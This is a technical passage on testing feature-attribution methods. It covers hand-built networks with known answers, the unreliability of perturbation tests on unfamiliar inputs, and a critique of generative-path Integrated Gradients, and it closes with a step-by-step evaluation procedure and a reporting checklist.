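### Unfamiliar inputs and known answers

Every test in this section except FunnyBirds gives the model kinds of input that may not have appeared in its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Hooker and colleagues, according to which the model's erratic responses to such inputs could fully explain why an attribution appears faithful. Their remedy, a retraining test called ROAR, changes the model being examined and requires a full training run for every point on the curve.

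A network whose workings are known in advance avoids the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab* that designing the data is not enough to know how a network works. They trained a network on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both indicated the class. It reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution that highlighted both sets of objects would have been wrong about the network.

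They therefore set the weights by hand as well. Their main network finds the most common colour in a picture. Its early layers output 1 for each pixel whose red, green and blue values all match a given colour and 0 for every other pixel. Later layers count the matches, and the count for each colour is its logit. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so its size and structure are conventional, but anyone can determine the correct attribution by looking at the picture.

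For such a network, a correct attribution also passes the sum tests. If a picture has 30 red pixels, the logit for red is 30, and scores of 1 for each red pixel add up to exactly 30. Repainting ten of those pixels in the background colour lowers the logit by 10, which equals the sum of their scores, so the deletion error is zero.

Zhang and colleagues can also switch on a second mode that imitates how trained networks react to unfamiliar data. In this mode, extra channels respond to any colour outside the designed set and connect at random to the counting layers. Repainting the ten pixels in such a colour then changes the logit unpredictably, so even the correct attribution gets a large deletion error. Zhang and colleagues conclude from experiments with this mode that the usual perturbation tests are unreliable.

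The hand-built network also exposed errors that would not show up in the sum of the scores or in a heatmap. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, found the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to others, even when they were close together and had similar colours. Failing this test is a reason to doubt a method elsewhere, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour because counting colours is much simpler than recognizing a cat.

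Several groups have recently relied on masking tests to improve Integrated Gradients. They replaced the straight line from a black image with a curved path produced by a generative model, a network that creates images, and reported large gains. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline. Under completeness, the total depends on the baseline and the input but not on the path, so a different path can only move credit from one feature to another. The KL fidelity score is therefore the same for every path between the same two endpoints and can't help choose between them.

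In their experiments, straightening the curved paths preserved or improved the results. Randomly swapping the generated baselines between images improved the deletion results in every setting. Drawing the baseline from plain Gaussian noise, without a generative model, matched or beat the generative methods on insertion and deletion. Averaging over several noise images did best of 15 methods on seven of nine measures. They also found that the competing method DiffIG steers its paths with a reward trained on the difference between insertion and deletion, the same measure used to test it. With the steering turned off, its published results keep 96 to 99 per cent of their value.

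These findings undermine the case for generative paths. They are weaker evidence that noise is the right baseline, because the nine measures include insertion and deletion, which have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe. DiffIG and SLOCm also illustrate that a good result on a test is not independent evidence for an explanation that the test helped to choose.

### A procedure for an evaluation

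The sequence below is based on the strengths and weaknesses of these tests. It starts with the quick ones, which catch mistakes that would make the later results unreliable.

1. **Decide what the scores are meant to be.** If they are amounts that build up to the output, all the steps apply. If they are rates, like gradients, replace steps 3 to 5 with infidelity under small noise, or with DPC. If they only rank the features, go from step 2 to step 6.
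2. **Test the code on a model with a known answer.** A linear model will do, because each feature's correct contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. A hand-built network like the colour counter is a harder test.
3. **Compute the KL fidelity score from the raw scores, for every class.** Compute the score of an empty attribution on the same inputs, and look at the largest residuals.
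4. **Add the method's own constant and compute the score again.** This is the baseline logits for Integrated Gradients, the average output for SHAP and the intercept for LIME. If the score is still poor, find the single multiplier that lowers it most, which shows whether the scale is to blame.
5. **Measure deletion and insertion errors on random sets of patches.** Twenty sets at each of five sizes take 100 runs of the model per picture for each test, and every run returns the logits of all the classes. Use the method's own baseline as the filling, then repeat with a different one.
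6. **Draw insertion and deletion curves.** Compare them with the curves for a random order of the features, on the same model.
7. **Replace the model's weights with random numbers and recompute the attributions.** They should change substantially.

Step 5 needs two reference points, the empty attribution and an even split of the output among all the patches. The even split sums exactly to the output but contains no information about the patches. If a method with a KL fidelity score near zero predicts the effect of removing patches no better than the even split does, its good score is not evidence that it identifies which patches matter. This conclusion is firmer if it holds with both black and blurred fillings. If the ranking of the methods reverses when the filling changes from black to blurred, the test has probably measured the model's response to the filling.

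The KL fidelity score can't replace step 7. A complete method reproduces a random network's output as exactly as a trained one's, so it scores perfectly even if its attributions reflect nothing the model has learned. A measure of stability, such as the largest change in the attribution scores when the input changes slightly, is useful only alongside other tests. Yeh and colleagues warn that an attribution that is the same for every input would be perfectly stable. Researchers who use any of these tests to choose a method's settings should report final results on other pictures.

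*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items for reporting attributions, among them the exact output explained, the baseline, the sampling and the known failure modes. In one of its examples, a report on Integrated Gradients states that it used 200 steps and that the result differed by less than 1 per cent from a run with 2,000. The checklist concerns attributions of a single output, so it has no items for the number of classes, the intercept or the score of an empty attribution. A report of a KL fidelity score needs these as well:

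| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Logits, log-probabilities or probabilities |
| Features | Pixels, patches or tokens, and any resizing, clipping or rescaling of the scores |
| Baseline | The image or distribution used, and its logits |
| Intercept or other constant | Its value for each class, and the score with and without it |
| Steps or samples | Their number, the random seed and the remaining completeness error |
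| Classes | How many there are, and whether each has its own attribution |
| Empty attribution | Its score on the same inputs |
| Divergence | Direction, unit, mean, median and the meaning of the error bar |
| Masked tests | Sizes and number of the sets, and each filling used |
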